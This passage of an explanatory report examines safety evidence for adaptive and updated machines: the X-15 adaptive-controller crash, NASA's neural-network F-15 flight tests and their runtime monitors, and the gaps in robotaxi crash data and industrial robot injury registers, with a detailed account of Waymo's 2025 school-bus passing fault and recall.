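None of this shows that commercial robots commonly learn while they work. Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed systems should never stop learning, but their two examples of commercial systems that keep learning, Cursor Tab and Lyft's matching algorithm, are both software. When they discuss robots, they describe the sim-to-real gap, which is a reason for a robot to keep learning, but they give no example of a commercial robot that does.

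### Aircraft that adapted in flight

Aircraft engineers tried adaptation during operation much earlier, on machines where a mistake could kill the pilot. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had little effect in thin air and a strong effect lower down, so the controller had to keep changing its gain, meaning how far it moved the surfaces in response to a given motion. On the third X-15, a Honeywell system called the MH-96 adjusted the gain automatically. It raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the aircraft was close to instability, and then lowered it a little.

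On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance affected the controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, let the aircraft turn away from its flight path, probably because he misread an instrument, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin but was then diving into denser air, where the MH-96 needed to reduce the gain. The control surfaces were already swinging back and forth as fast as they could, and the gain stayed too high. The aircraft pitched violently and broke up, killing Adams.

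The adaptive system was one of several causes, along with the electrical fault, the instrument display and the pilot's possible disorientation. It had worked well enough on the aircraft's 64 earlier flights. But 64 flights without a loss establish with 95% confidence only that the chance of a loss is below about 1 in 22 per flight, by the calculation used for the packing arms. None of those flights had tested the system in a dive that followed a spin. In 2010, Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated the flight and argued that an adaptive controller based on modern stability theory could have kept control.

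The MH-96 adjusted a few numbers by a fixed rule. In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested neural networks on a modified F-15. The first version used a network that engineers had trained on the ground. In a later version, the network's weights changed during flight, and its output corrected the commands of a conventional controller. To imitate damage, engineers locked one of the horizontal tail surfaces in place, and pilots tried to fly in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network's help. If something went wrong, the pilot could return to the aircraft's ordinary controls.

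In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported that the network generally improved the pitch response, but that pilots tended to get into roll oscillations, in which the pilot and the aircraft keep overcorrecting for each other. Because the pilot was also adapting to the damage, a test of the network alone might not have revealed the oscillations.

The project also produced tools for monitoring the learning itself. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Johann Schumann and Pramod Gupta built one that estimated how uncertain the network's output was as its weights changed. If the estimated range became too wide, engineers had a reason to distrust the correction. Researchers at West Virginia University monitored whether the learning was settling down. Their method relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity $V$ that is zero when the network has reached a stable solution and positive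 otherwise. While learning settles, $V$ should keep falling:

$$V > 0, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} < 0$$

If $V$ starts to rise, the network is moving away from a stable solution, perhaps before the change is visible in the aircraft's motion. But a falling $V$ doesn't guarantee that a pilot will avoid oscillations, because the network can settle on corrections that make the aircraft harder to fly. Most of the runtime monitors described earlier have no measure like $V$, because they monitor a policy that doesn't change during operation.

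These methods did not become routine in passenger aircraft, for several likely reasons. Engineers already had a simpler solution called gain scheduling, in which they calculate gains for each speed and altitude in advance and test them before the first passenger flight. A learning controller helps most after unusual damage, which is too rare for airlines to collect much evidence of the controller's benefit. Certification also requires a defined piece of software, but the weights of a network that learns in flight can change between take-off and landing. European guidance still excludes such systems.

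### Robotaxi crashes and software versions

Robotaxis are closer to the packing arms, because their makers change them mainly by releasing new versions. In its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA publishes the reports as data files that anyone can download.

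The report form has a field for the version of the automated driving system. But Consumer Reports points out in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that a company may have three fields withheld as confidential: the version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the description of the crash. An outsider would most need these fields to find out whether an update caused a crash. The date helps only a little, because a company that releases updates in stages has at least two versions on the road at once.

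Crash reports are also hard to compare over time. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that a company's access to crash data may affect what it reports. A 2026 NHTSA notice describes changes to the reporting rules, including a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles. If the number of published crashes fell after that change, part of the fall would come from the threshold rather than better software.

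Recall filings are more informative about software versions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 robotaxis and defines the faulty software as every version before the 7 November 2024 release. Waymo filed the report on 12 May 2025, six months after that release. Outsiders can therefore link some faults to a range of versions, but only if the faults lead to a recall, and after a delay.

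Even complete data would contain few severe crashes per version. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, a version in general use for seven weeks would cover about 14 million miles. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a version as dangerous as the average human driver would have an 84% chance of causing no deaths in that time. A version twice as dangerous would still have a 70% chance.

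Waymo mostly compares its cars with people, and says the cars do better than statistically comparable human drivers. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The company said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Even if the model is right, it doesn't show whether the car would have braked better or worse with its previous software.

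Before Lyft let its matching algorithm learn in service, it ran extensive switchback experiments, according to Behdin and colleagues. It alternated between the old and new algorithms in the same city and compared the results. A robotaxi company could do the same with versions of its driving software. This would account for weather, traffic and roadworks much better than a comparison with last year's crashes.

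### How Waymo's cars began passing school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed correctly and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

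The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and it had not caused this problem before. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, so the car drove on to clear the road.

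| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later links to the fault; a car also drives round a school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches the fleet in stages |
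| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another stopped bus in Austin, Texas |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker's mistake |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Several groups noticed the problem. Waymo says that its monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, and that its engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. Fleet monitoring worked here, but several weeks after the release had reached most cars. NHTSA acted on a news report. According to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car in Atlanta stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near students who were getting off. The agency had one report at that point but thought there had very likely been others, given how far the fleet drove each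 week.

Austin's school district then checked recordings from its bus cameras, which film passing cars, and found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district's assistant police chief said no bus driver had reported a Waymo, in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

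Waymo links only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The 19 violations the district reported began earlier, in the first week of the school year, according to FOX 7 Austin. Most of the fleet did not have the new software until mid-September, so the earliest violations probably happened under an older version and had another cause. If so, correcting the August fault could not have prevented every violation. Outsiders can't check this, because nobody has published which version each car was running.

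The fault would have been hard to find before release. A Waymo executive said in January 2026 that the company's cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week. If the fleet had 2,000 encounters a week in the autumn, 12 citations in seven weeks would mean about one per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test with 1,000 ordinary encounters would have had a 42% chance of missing the fault. The true failure rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. Even so, staged cases would have been a better test, as with the torn cartons.

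The fix stopped the car from giving other vehicles' progress priority over the requirement to wait for the bus. Waymo did not return the fleet to the software from before August, which would also have removed every other improvement since then. The regulator seems to have known little about the fix while Waymo was installing it. After the district had documented its 19 cases, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a software fix and whether it planned a recall. For software like this, a recall is mostly a legal record of a repair already made. Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, two weeks after the last car had received the update.

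### Whether the violations continued

FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that the Austin school district told Waymo about five violations in November that happened after the company said it had updated the software. The update didn't reach every car until 17 November, so these five may have involved cars that didn't yet have it. The whole fleet had the update by 1 December, when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 violations in Austin by mid-January, although Blad gives 23 later that month.

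By the higher total, Austin had 19 violations in about 12.6 weeks up to 14 November, or 1.5 a week, and five in the next two months. If three weeks of those two months were holidays, the later rate was about 0.9 a week. The fix may have helped, but if the underlying rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would still happen by chance about one time in five. The counts are also not adjusted for how many Waymo cars were driving in Austin in each period.

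One of the later cases had little to do with the original fault. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers did no better. To explain this event, an investigator needs the car's query, the worker's answer, and a record of what the worker could see.

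In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to assess the fix and find the causes of the later incidents. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The fix could still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 25 in the 30 school weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than 60%. The public can't calculate the real rates because the total is withheld from the agency's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on a small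 website about robot failures.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is the company's own statement, and violations lead to citations only if a camera or a police officer records them. The period also includes the summer holidays. Still, several school months without a citation would be a clear improvement on the previous autumn in Austin, and would suggest that changes made after the recall did more than the original fix. The inquiry was still open in late November.

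Unlike the public, the regulator can ask for the missing information. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo a week before the recall, NHTSA asks for the software version at each incident, in enough detail to capture both software and hardware updates. It also asks for every relevant change since March 2020, with the versions before and after it, and for changes planned in the next 120 days. Finally, it asks how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate. With good answers, NHTSA could compare versions properly.

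A company can also respond by restricting what the machine does, as Waymo did in other recalls. After its cars were found entering closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo limited freeway driving while it worked on the software, according to a recall letter from NHTSA. The problem persisted. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of such incidents, and that the company stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed two more recalls. Waymo had still not finished the fix for closed lanes. Limiting operations works at once and needs no new policy, but the company loses business and so may lift the limit too early.

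### Injuries from industrial and service robots

No public case seems to trace an injury from an industrial or service robot to a policy update, continued learning or drift. This is only weak evidence that such injuries don't happen, because the registers can hardly show these causes.

Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. He had to search the written descriptions for keywords. Most of the deaths involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance. Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen later found 77 robot-related accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. These reports give the date, the employer, the injury and a short description, but have no field for the software version or the hours on a gearbox. Most of the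 robots probably ran fixed programs, so the figures are weak evidence about learned policies.

A register that omits version numbers can hide a dangerous update even if it records every injury. Suppose a type of arm normally causes 50 injuries a year across all its users, and the maker gives 10% of the arms a new version that triples their injury rate. The yearly total rises from 50 to 60, but chance alone would produce a total at least that high about one year in eleven. If the register included versions, investigators would see about 15 injuries on the updated arms instead of the expected five. Chance would produce a count at least that high less than once in 4,000 years.

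Injury registers also leave out near misses. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault, so an injury register would not have included it. The fault became public because passing a stopped bus is an offence, the buses carried cameras, and a school district looked through the recordings. If an updated packing arm swings a little too close to a walkway, probably no traffic law is broken and nobody outside the company is filming. Unless the arm hits someone, the only record may be in the maker's logs.
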